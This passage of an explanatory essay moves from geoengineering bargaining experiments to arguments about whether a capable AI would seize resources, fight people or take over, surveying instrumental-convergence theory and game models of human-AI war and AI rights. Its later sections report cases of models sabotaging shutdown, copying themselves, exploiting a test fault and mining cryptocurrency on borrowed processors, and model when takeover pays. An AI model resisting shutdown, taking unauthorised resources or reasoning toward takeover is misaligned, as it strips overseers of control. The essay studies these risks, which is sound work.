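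Other groups could also choose negative amounts, which undid what others had produced. Their average total was 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but they earned only 34 per cent of the maximum, less than half what they would have earned by doing nothing. Even the teams that wanted a total of 2, which had the most to gain from undoing the others' work, earned 33 tokens a round instead of 70.

Theory had predicted that escalation would leave the groups with 67 per cent of the maximum. The teams escalated less than predicted, and lost 22 per cent of the maximum that way. They lost another 44 per cent because the total swung widely from round to round. It was zero or lower in 23 per cent of rounds, 15 or higher in 16 per cent, and exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent. If the teams at the extremes had all gone to their limits, they would have cancelled each other out and left the middle teams to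 set the total. Instead many held back, perhaps to avoid escalation, and nobody could predict by how much. The swings were much smaller when only two teams played.

Real governments could probably avoid some of these swings. The teams had to choose at the same moment and couldn't talk to each other, while governments could watch the flights and adjust over months. But the teams knew exactly what everyone wanted and what each unit would do, whereas a government that saw an unusually cold year might not know whether its rivals or natural variation had caused it. The teams also had no chance to sign a treaty first, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens after talks fail than of whether the threat of counter-measures would make talks succeed.

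*Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar game with 192 students in Wyoming. The students played as individuals in groups of three, with new partners each round. The free drivers were milder, producing 6.4 units on average when theory predicted 10. But the other players added 3.6 between them, so the total was still 10.0. If countries behaved in the same way, the planet would get as much excess cooling as theory predicts, though the free driver wouldn't pay for all of it.

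When players had different amounts to spend, the total fell slightly, to 9.2. Counter-measures again brought the average close to 6, at great expense. The players put about half as much effort into cooling and undoing it as theory predicted, but earned only 25 to 50 per cent of the maximum because they coordinated badly.

### Paying the free driver to stop

A country that suffers from too much cooling could pay the free driver to cool the planet less, much as the farmer could pay the shoot owner to accept a dry basin. In *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) added such payments to the Bologna game but did not include counter-measures.

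Suppose one team wants a total of 10 units and another wants 2. Without a deal, the first produces 10 units and earns 110 tokens, and the second earns 70. If the first team produced only 2 units, it would earn 62 and the second would earn 150. The second team would gain 80 and the first would lose 48, so any payment between 48 and 80 tokens from the second to the first would leave both better off.

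Many teams missed this opportunity. One version of the game limited offers to a few sensible amounts and, in groups of six, required both free drivers to cut back before either got paid. Even then, payments were made only 48 per cent of the time in pairs and 28 per cent in groups of six. Senders often offered too little, and free drivers turned down some offers that would have benefited them. The payments raised total earnings only modestly.

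This failure is hard to explain with the usual causes of conflict. Everyone knew everyone else's payoffs, so no one could bluff about them, and the computer made the payment automatically once the free driver had done what the sender asked. Countries would have neither advantage. A government might exaggerate how much cooling it wanted in order to get paid for doing less, and countries would have to keep up payments for decades. But diplomats can spend years negotiating a price, while the teams could not discuss their offers.

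### Rules and plans in 2026

The world hasn't decided whether to use sunlight reflection technology (Kushnir, 2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*). Governments have proposed two resolutions on it at the UN Environment Assembly, but neither passed, according to Lazard. In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention agreed to hold off on geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, except for small experiments. That decision isn't legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. A 1977 treaty bans changing the environment as a weapon, but a country that cooled the planet for its own comfort could deny any hostile purpose.

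Some researchers argue that the existing legal duty to take precautions means not using solar geoengineering at all, as the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement wants governments to make that commitment explicit. Such a treaty would resemble the moratorium in the model and share its weakness. A country that suffers badly from heat gives up the most by signing, and has more reason to leave as the planet warms. Other countries would probably notice a breach, because large fleets of high-flying aircraft would be hard to hide.

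Some governments have moved to ban solar geoengineering within their own borders. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters of the American bans believe that aircraft are already secretly spraying the public with chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes state and federal bans on research because scientists need to learn what good or harm the technology would do. A local ban also does little to protect residents, since haze released elsewhere would still drift over them.

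Private investors are also funding the field. The start-up Stardust Solutions raised 60 million dollars in 2025 to develop reflective particles, which it says it would use only on behalf of governments. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. If Horton and colleagues are right about aircraft and power, a company could develop the particles but would need a government's support to cool the planet.

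Pressure to use the technology may grow if emissions stay high. In November 2026 the UN climate conference in Antalya ended without agreement on its main decision, after the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers European officials four scenarios set in 2036 to test possible rules before anyone needs them.

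Horton and colleagues recommend that the United States and China start talking about solar geoengineering now, through scientists and former officials if governments aren't ready. They also want poorer countries to have a real say. These aims may conflict, because an agreement between the two powers would settle most of what matters before anyone else joined the talks. In the model, B has influence only if it can warm the planet, agree to share the costs or make trouble in some other way. Many of the countries most exposed to heat and changing rainfall have little ability to do any of these things.

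## Would an AI with other goals take what people need?

People could one day have as little influence as those countries if someone built an AI system far more capable than humans. Some researchers expect such a system to take the land, energy and materials that people live on, without any wish to harm them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Someone builds a very capable AI whose goal does not include human welfare.
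2. More matter and energy would help it to achieve almost any goal.
3. People depend on the same matter and energy.
4. The AI can take them, and people can't stop it.

If all four are true, people suffer displacement, whether the AI's goal is to make paperclips or to calculate the digits of pi.

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep running, prevent changes to its goal and gather resources, because otherwise it would achieve less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea *instrumental convergence* in 2012. He also argued for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had already imagined a machine that turns the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

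Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, have argued most forcefully that such an AI would take what people need. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares quotes Yudkowsky's summary that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". In a 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares compared people to the ants that die when builders put up a skyscraper.

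Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this danger the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans share ancestors, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what humans do. The comparison shows that people could displace a physically stronger animal without hating it. It is weaker evidence that an AI would want what people need, because natural selection gave humans their appetite for food and land, while companies train AI systems and can at least try to influence their goals. Mountain gorilla numbers also rose once enough people wanted them to survive, so the outcome for people depends largely on whether a capable AI would give their survival any weight.

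### A universe of regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the second step into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions. At each time step an agent chooses an action for every region, and each region's next state is determined by that action and the region's current state. Some actions use up resources, such as energy, materials or machines, and others produce them. The agent can move resources between regions, but the regions don't otherwise affect each other.

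The agent scores each region's final state, adds up the scores and carries out the plan with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region whose score is the same whatever happens there.

The proofs rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that gives back all the resources it needs and produces some more. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Suppose a region offers a cheap lunch, and the agent can spare the resources to start it. They prove three things:

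- An agent that is indifferent to the region loses nothing by taking the cheap lunch, so at least one of its best plans takes resources there.
- If those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, all of its best plans take resources there.
- The same holds for an agent that is not indifferent, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

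For example, an agent might score 100 in the rest of the universe without any resources from the region where people live, and 103 with them. If the best and worst possible outcomes in that region differ by less than 3 points to the agent, it will take some of those resources.

Their illustration is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also use a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s in the regions that matter to it. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. People live in the first, and the agent is indifferent to it.

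| | People's region | Other region | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1100 | 0000 | 0 |
| Agent leaves people alone | 1100 | XX11 | 2 |
| Agent burns the people's bits | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |

The agent doubles its score by burning the people's region. Now suppose it values that region, and a 1 there counts twice as much as a 1 elsewhere. Its best plan is then to fill the region with 1s, which scores 9, while leaving the region alone scores only 6. If people need the pattern 1100 to live, they lose it in both cases.

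### What the result depends on

The agent in the model always finds the best possible plan, which no real system could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model can't predict when a more limited system would start taking resources.

The agent must also have a use for what it takes. If it can already reach its highest possible score without the resources in the people's region, it does not need them, although it loses nothing by taking them.

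People's ability to resist also matters. If they can switch the system off or wreck its equipment, it may lose more than it gains by trying to take their resources. The model has only one planner, so this resistance appears in it only as a loss that the agent foresees.

The general theorems prove only that the agent takes something from the region, which could be as little as a truckload of sand. In the toy universe, the agent takes almost everything, because every bit is equally easy to burn and the agent nearly always has a use for the energy.

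Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the real Earth is worth taking. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about 100 million joules of energy. Burning all the plants and animals would therefore yield only as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and it could be done only once. An AI that planned for the long term would gain far more by covering the land with solar panels, which would leave no room for farms.

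### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims. The weakest is that power would be useful for a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, but its supporters often defend only the weakest. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

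Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, applies this criticism to the model of regions. He argues that an agent with no concern for people would unsurprisingly treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without a thought for the beans. The theorem about agents with some concern for people is more interesting, but it doesn't show how much concern a real system would have. Designers could give the people's region a large weight.

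In the toy universe that would not be enough, because the agent would fill the region with 1s. The designers would also have to make the agent value the right things. One way Thorstad suggests to limit the damage is for the agent to estimate the probability that people would consider an action acceptable, and multiply the action's value by that probability. An action worth 1,000 with a 1 per cent chance of being acceptable would then count for only 10. This rule would help if engineers could reliably give it to a system, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they can.

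Thorstad also complains that the models make the agent a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why it shouldn't. He tried one of Russell's scenarios, in which an AI that must cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with that aim and asked if it would do this. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

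A system may not act the way its written answers suggest. In his podcast interview, Soares pointed out that chatbots can explain that someone with signs of psychosis should get some sleep, yet some have encouraged users' delusions in real conversations. Thorstad's test is good evidence that a capable system would understand the objection to giving people tumours, but weaker evidence that it would therefore refrain from doing so.

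In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what anyone could predict about a superintelligent agent without knowing its goals. He imagines drawing its desires at random from all possible desires, and looks for choices it would then make more often than if it picked among its options at random. He finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to gather resources.

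Acquiring resources has downsides for an agent, and they may outweigh the benefits. If an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time it spends developing technology or collecting raw materials delays the milk. Gallow argues that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so people who reply that the downsides would be small for a superintelligence are assuming something about its desires.

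He accepts that having more choices later may sometimes go together with having more resources. He also agrees with Bostrom that agents tend to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be rational about means and ends without protecting its present goals. If they are right, a rational system might let its makers correct a dangerous goal.

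### More power for any goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea against Gallow and Thorstad. He also assumes that the agent's goals are random, but he defines power as the range of probabilities the agent can give to different outcomes.

Suppose an agent can influence which of three outcomes occurs. With a small computer, it can give any one of them a 50 per cent chance and each of the others 25 per cent. With a large computer, those chances become 80 per cent and 10 per cent. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better with the large computer, whichever outcome it likes most. If only one outcome is worth anything to the agent, it would accept a 37 per cent risk of getting nothing in exchange for the large computer, since 0.63 × 0.8 is slightly more than 0.5.

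Few real options are better for every goal. If an option makes one outcome more likely and another less likely, nobody can predict whether an agent will choose it without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is real but often predicts little. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. The worry that an AI would take what people need therefore applies more to a system that could take over outright than to one that would have to work for each extra resource.

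### Many aims at once

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the idea of an agent with one overriding goal. People have many aims, which depend on the situation and often conflict. For example, a hungry person eats freely and later worries about gaining weight. Heylighen thinks intelligence needs this flexibility, because having competing aims prevents any one of them from being pursued to an extreme.

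He argues that language models also lack a fixed goal of their own. They get their goals from users' requests and choose each step of an answer because it is plausible in context. Since they learn what is plausible from human writing, they absorb human values too. For example, a model planning a paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material.

A system that judged every step by a single goal would face an impossible amount of calculation. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, a system would have to plan for termites, rust, meteorites and countless other threats, and for the side effects of each remedy.

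This objection is strong when applied to a machine that works everything out from one formula, but a system could gather resources without working that way. People rely on rules of thumb and have many conflicting aims, yet they have displaced most of the world's wild mammals. Many modest aims, each tied to particular situations, can together require an enormous amount of land.

Companies also train AI systems by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may make them more persistent than training on human writing alone would. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 had to break into failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy output the secret it was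 meant to find. Yudkowsky attributes this persistence to training on hard problems. In this test o1 did go beyond what its testers expected, though it took only the access it needed for the task.

Even a system that wanted power might take far less than everything. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without wiping out its rivals, because it may care at least somewhat about the welfare of people in other countries.

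### The price of sparing people

How much an AI would have to care about people to spare them depends partly on how much it would lose by doing so. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy. At about 100 watts each, the bodies of 8 billion people use 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing their food takes much more.

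The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave people alone. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of 170 billion dollars, won't give you 77 dollars just because he can afford to, though that is as small a fraction of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. An AI also wouldn't have to choose between Earth and the rest of the solar system. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares note that people took the chimpanzees' habitat in addition to keeping their own land.

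Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, puts more weight than this argument does on how little an AI would lose by sparing people. In a comment on Soares's post, he guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of what the AI would lose by sparing them is time. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and he guesses that keeping Earth fit for people would slow the AI down by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on many other things they care about only a little.

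The theorem about agents with some concern helps to identify the point of disagreement, which is whether an AI would care about people's survival at all. If an AI could add a billionth to its total score by taking Earth from people, but their survival was worth a millionth of that total, it would lose a thousand times as much as it gained. If their survival was worth nothing to it, even a billionth would be a reason to take Earth. Soares says his post is about an AI that is completely indifferent, while Christiano thinks it is hard to be confident that any AI would be.

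These tiny fractions apply only to an AI that can use the resources of space. One that could reach only Earth's resources would give up a much larger share by leaving people their farms, cities and power stations. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He mostly fears conflict before any AI is secure. AI systems at war with each other might need to grab resources quickly, and a fairly weak one might find it easier to kill people than to guard against them. Some systems might also want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the whole Earth into a data centre.

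### The wrong kind of concern

Soares doubts that an AI would spare people just because doing so would take few resources. One of his two main reasons is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them all. Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from human interference using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

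The other reply is that an AI that cared slightly about people would probably care in the wrong way. People valued some traits of wolves and bred wolves into dogs, and an AI might alter people in the same way. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, describes an AI that wants free people to get what they want. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or preserve the values of the 2020s forever. It might also decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

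These examples make it plausible that an AI that cares a little about people could still give them terrible lives, but they don't show that it usually would. People bred dogs from wolves, but they have also let wild wolves return to much of Europe because enough people like wolves as they are.

Christiano asks whether people would survive, while Soares cares most about whether humanity would get to shape a wonderful future across the universe. Soares said he hadn't thought much about whether people might survive in some small corner of the universe. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect people to lose control than to expect everyone to die.

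### Goals with a limit

An AI with a goal that can be fully met might not need to displace anyone. For example, a small workshop is enough to make a thousand paperclips. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can use any amount of metal.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have a great many preferences, some of them open-ended. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they add that one unsatisfied preference is enough to leave an agent unsatisfied. An AI with 99 modest goals that also wants as many paperclips as possible still has a use for all the metal on Earth.

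An agent with a limited goal can also have reasons to want more than it needs. Suppose it wants to keep a thousand paperclips safe, and any warehouse has a 1 per cent chance of burning down. Storing another thousand in a second warehouse cuts the chance of losing everything to 0.01 per cent, and a third cuts it to 0.0001 per cent. Each extra warehouse helps, but the third adds only a hundredth as much safety as the second. A small drawback, or a slight concern for whoever owns the land, would soon be enough to stop the agent from adding more.

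Yudkowsky thinks competition between companies would select against easygoing AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. An easygoing AI might also create a more ambitious one to do its work, if that took the least effort.

Companies want systems that work hard, but hard work doesn't require an unlimited goal. Yudkowsky's own example is Stockfish, a chess program that competes for every pawn. It doesn't try to get more computers, because its search covers only moves on the board. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a system that can act in the wider world has more ways to pursue its goal.

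Developers might be able to reduce conflict with AI systems that have limited goals by satisfying those goals. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources. If a system wants a high score from its grader, its developers can easily provide one. Some models may also prefer not to be retired, or to keep having a voice through a blog. Redwood Research does not expect this approach to keep working at every level of AI capability.

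### What tests of recent systems have found

Researchers have found small-scale signs of the behaviour Omohundro predicted. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues gave language models tasks in which they might seek such advantages. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself without being asked.

Also in 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that its computer would shut down before it finished. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown despite being told to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then investigated why models did this. When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the models they tested complied. Wanting to finish a task is the kind of reason for staying switched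 on that Omohundro had in mind, but a clearer instruction was enough to remove it.

The case closest to resource-seeking arose during training rather than in a planned test. At the end of 2025, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that its agent, ROME, had used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to, which took computing power away from the training. The team gave few details, so it is hard to tell whether the agent was pursuing a goal of its own or had happened to find a strange way to use its tools.

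None of these systems could have taken what people need. If Tarsney is right that power-seeking becomes easier to predict when near-absolute power is within reach, good behaviour by weaker systems is limited evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

### Data centres and their neighbours

The computers that run AI already use electricity and land that people want for other purposes, but for now the competition is between people. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, though demand is much heavier in some places. PJM runs the largest power grid in the United States, and its independent monitor calculated that data centres had added about 9.3 billion dollars to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26. Other customers pay part of that cost.

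In Prince William County, Virginia, developers planned data centres on more than 800 hectares beside a Civil War battlefield. County officials approved the plan in 2023, but residents sued, and in 2025 a judge struck down the approval because the county had not given proper public notice. The neighbours also disagreed with each other, since some landowners had wanted to sell.

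## Would people and AI systems fight or reach a settlement?

If an AI system wanted resources that people need, the two sides could divide them without a fight. They would have reason to bargain only if neither could impose its will on the other. People can switch off a weak system, and a vastly stronger one would have little reason to offer them anything. Between those extremes, war would harm both sides, so both should prefer some division to fighting. *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), argues that they might fight anyway, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow quickly, and because the two sides would share few of the conventions that limit human wars.

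Goldstein uses "war" to mean any large, sustained violence in pursuit of a goal, so the AI side would not need a government. It could be one system, many copies of one system, or a group of different systems that vote online and pool their money. He imagines cooperation among AI systems starting small, with labor strikes at companies that use AI workers.

### Misjudging the other side's strength

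A system's test score is weak evidence of its chance of winning a war. There has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from, weapons that kill people may not affect software, and developers can't fully explain how their systems make decisions.

This uncertainty need not cause a war, because both sides could be equally unsure and agree on the odds. Goldstein expects them to disagree because they may analyse evidence differently, each may bluff, and many people may assume that an AI can never be more than an obedient tool. Suppose the two sides dispute a prize of 100, and war would cost each of them 10. People who are certain of winning expect 90 from war, so they will concede at most 10. An AI that gives itself more than a 20 per cent chance of winning expects more than 10 from war and will refuse that offer.

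The AI could correct the mistake by showing what it can do, but if it breaks into a power grid to prove that it can, engineers learn which fault to repair. Japan had the same difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. These would reduce misjudgement, but they could also show people that their advantage was running out.

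### Fighting before the balance shifts

Suppose there is a prize of 100 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war in the first period gets both prizes. Each side loses 10 by fighting. People would win with probability 0.6 now but only 0.1 later. War now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to people and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to the AI.

If the two sides keep the peace in the first period, a war in the second would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to people, so an AI that makes the second-period offer can keep the whole second prize. Even if the AI gives people all of the first prize, they end up with only 100. Fighting now is worth 110 to them, so they fight.

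| | People | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 110 | 70 | 180 |
| Best peace for people without a binding deal | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Binding deal that splits each prize 60–40 | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Both sides would gain from the binding deal, but the AI would have no reason to hand over 60 in the second period. This is the commitment problem. The AI can do the same calculation, see that people are about to attack, and strike first.

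A slower shift could prevent the war. If people's later chance of winning were 0.3 instead of 0.1, they could count on at least 20 in the second period, and peace could be worth up to 120 to them, which is more than war. The break-even chance is 0.2. The outcome also depends on who makes the later offer. If people made it, they could keep 20 even with a 0.1 chance of winning, because the AI would accept 80 rather than fight.

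Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift quickly. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they can help build their successors. He considers sudden jumps the most dangerous, because rivals can often adjust a bargain when power shifts gradually. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a jump. Goldstein therefore wants limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and on AI systems' ability to improve AI, though competing companies and countries would each be tempted to break them.

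Some disputes would be about power itself. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken people in the same way. Even a compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) also examines the off-switch. In one example, an AI earns 1 point in each period that it keeps running, and it values each period 1 per cent less than the one before. People have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in each period. If the AI accepts this risk, it can expect about 50 points. If it spends the first period taking control, it can expect 99 points minus whatever it loses in the takeover, so it gains by taking over if it loses fewer than about 49 points.

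Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes the AI far more dangerous than one that might lose. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, a takeover would be worthwhile only with a better than 51 per cent chance of success, even if the attempt itself used up no points. In the model, people could also keep the peace by promising never to shut the AI down, provided it believed them. It could then expect 100 points without fighting, so it would gain nothing by taking control.

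### Where would a war stop?

Enemies often limit a war without signing anything. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that they stop at lines both sides recognise, such as a river or the first use of nuclear weapons. He called these obvious limits *focal points*.

Goldstein illustrates the value of shared conventions with a game in which each side chooses to fight a limited or a total war. If both fight a limited war, each gets 0.4 of the prize. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If they choose differently, the side fighting a limited war gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A shared convention can give both sides that confidence.

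Many conventions that limit war depend on the two sides being alike. One army spares the other's cities so that the other will spare its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack it without killing other people.

Goldstein suggests publishing a price list that matches each human city with a group of AI computers, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so fighting could stop at its border. A territory would give them something to lose, but also a base that people don't control. The lack of focal points better explains why a war might escalate than why it would start. If both sides expect a war without limits, they have more to lose by starting one, which widens the bargaining range.

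### Property and contracts for AI systems

The law may make such a war more likely. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that AI systems are property, so a company can delete or retrain one whose goals differ from its own, and the police and courts would support the company. A capable system that expected this would have reason to attack first, and people who foresaw that would have reason to attack before it did. The article represents the situation with illustrative payoffs:

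| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be a fragile way to avoid war. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. If it obeyed, it might get 1,500 and people 3,500, and it would prefer that to the 1,000 it would get from war. But the arrangement has to give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right, because honoring it means giving something up.

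A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. In their model, each exchange gives both sides 3 points, and after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a one-sided attack. The game then looks like this:

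| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People trade | People 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The calculation assumes that both sides value a distant exchange as much as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more exchanges were needed, but it can also mean that no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3,000. The total can pass 5,000 only if the decline is smaller than 0.06 per cent. Frequent trade would help, because less time would pass between exchanges.

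Both sides also have to trust each other, since attacking is still the best response to an attack. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights in law would help by signalling that people intend to trade.

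Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these cases had similar abilities, and neither could easily do without the other.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their workings private, because these rights could shift the balance of power or hide a shift in it. They take no firm position on political rights, though Goldstein argued in an earlier paper for a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. In Africa, sharing power with herders was correlated with less violence, but this doesn't show that it reduced violence. AI systems, unlike herders, might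 also be able to copy themselves to win an election.

### Would people have anything to sell?

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to offer. They might still have something to offer even if AI systems were better at every task. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a lawyer who charges 1,000 dollars an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant 300 dollars because she can earn 500 in that time. Economists say the accountant has a *comparative advantage* in doing taxes.

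An AI might hire people for the same reason. Suppose it is short of computer chips and would need two hours of chip time to repair a server. If a person will do the repair in exchange for goods that take the AI one hour of chip time to produce, the AI saves an hour by hiring that person. But if the energy that keeps the person alive could run the AI's chips for another five hours, the AI would gain more by taking the energy.

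Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if the AI's scarcest resource is one that people need to live. This is a serious limit, since data centres already compete with other customers for electricity. They reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and end the shortage. But it might also build more chips until energy ran short again.

Trade also doesn't prevent displacement. An AI with property rights could buy farmland legally and cover it with solar panels. Every seller might be happy with the price, while people who owned no land could no longer afford food.

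### More players and more power

The two-player game leaves out differences among people and among AI systems. Salib and Goldstein note that a company gains from deleting an unwanted system while everyone else shares the risk that it fights back. AI systems might also compete with each other, and some might side with people.

The result also depends on how much the two sides need each other. Suppose an AI needs people to run its power stations, and people need the AI to run much of their economy, so a one-sided attack is worth only 2,500 to either. Neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, and they could keep the peace, which is worth 3,000 to each, without any new rights. If robots later ran the power stations, an attack might again be worth 5,000 to the AI, and the peace would fail. Early dependence may therefore give people only a limited time to set up lasting institutions.

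AI rights could shorten how long AI systems need people, because a system could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the war. They admit that a later war could be worse if people had lost all chance of winning it.

They would therefore combine the rights with duties. The law could ban AI systems from buying weapons and from improving themselves without human oversight, and require them to report how they use computing power. A system that owned property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. The penalty would depend on how much the offence helped the system escape control, even if it had not yet done any harm.

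Salib and Goldstein's answer depends on war being almost certain if AI systems have no rights. If a system had a goal it could fully satisfy, or people could keep it under control, letting it grow rich might create a danger that didn't exist before. Its growing wealth could also cause the shift in power in the two-period example, where people attack because their chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late, but that is good advice only if weak systems stay weak after getting rights.

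### Promises that a program can prove

In the two-period example, the AI could prevent the war by binding itself to give people 60 in each period. Software might make such promises possible, because another party could inspect the program that will carry them out.

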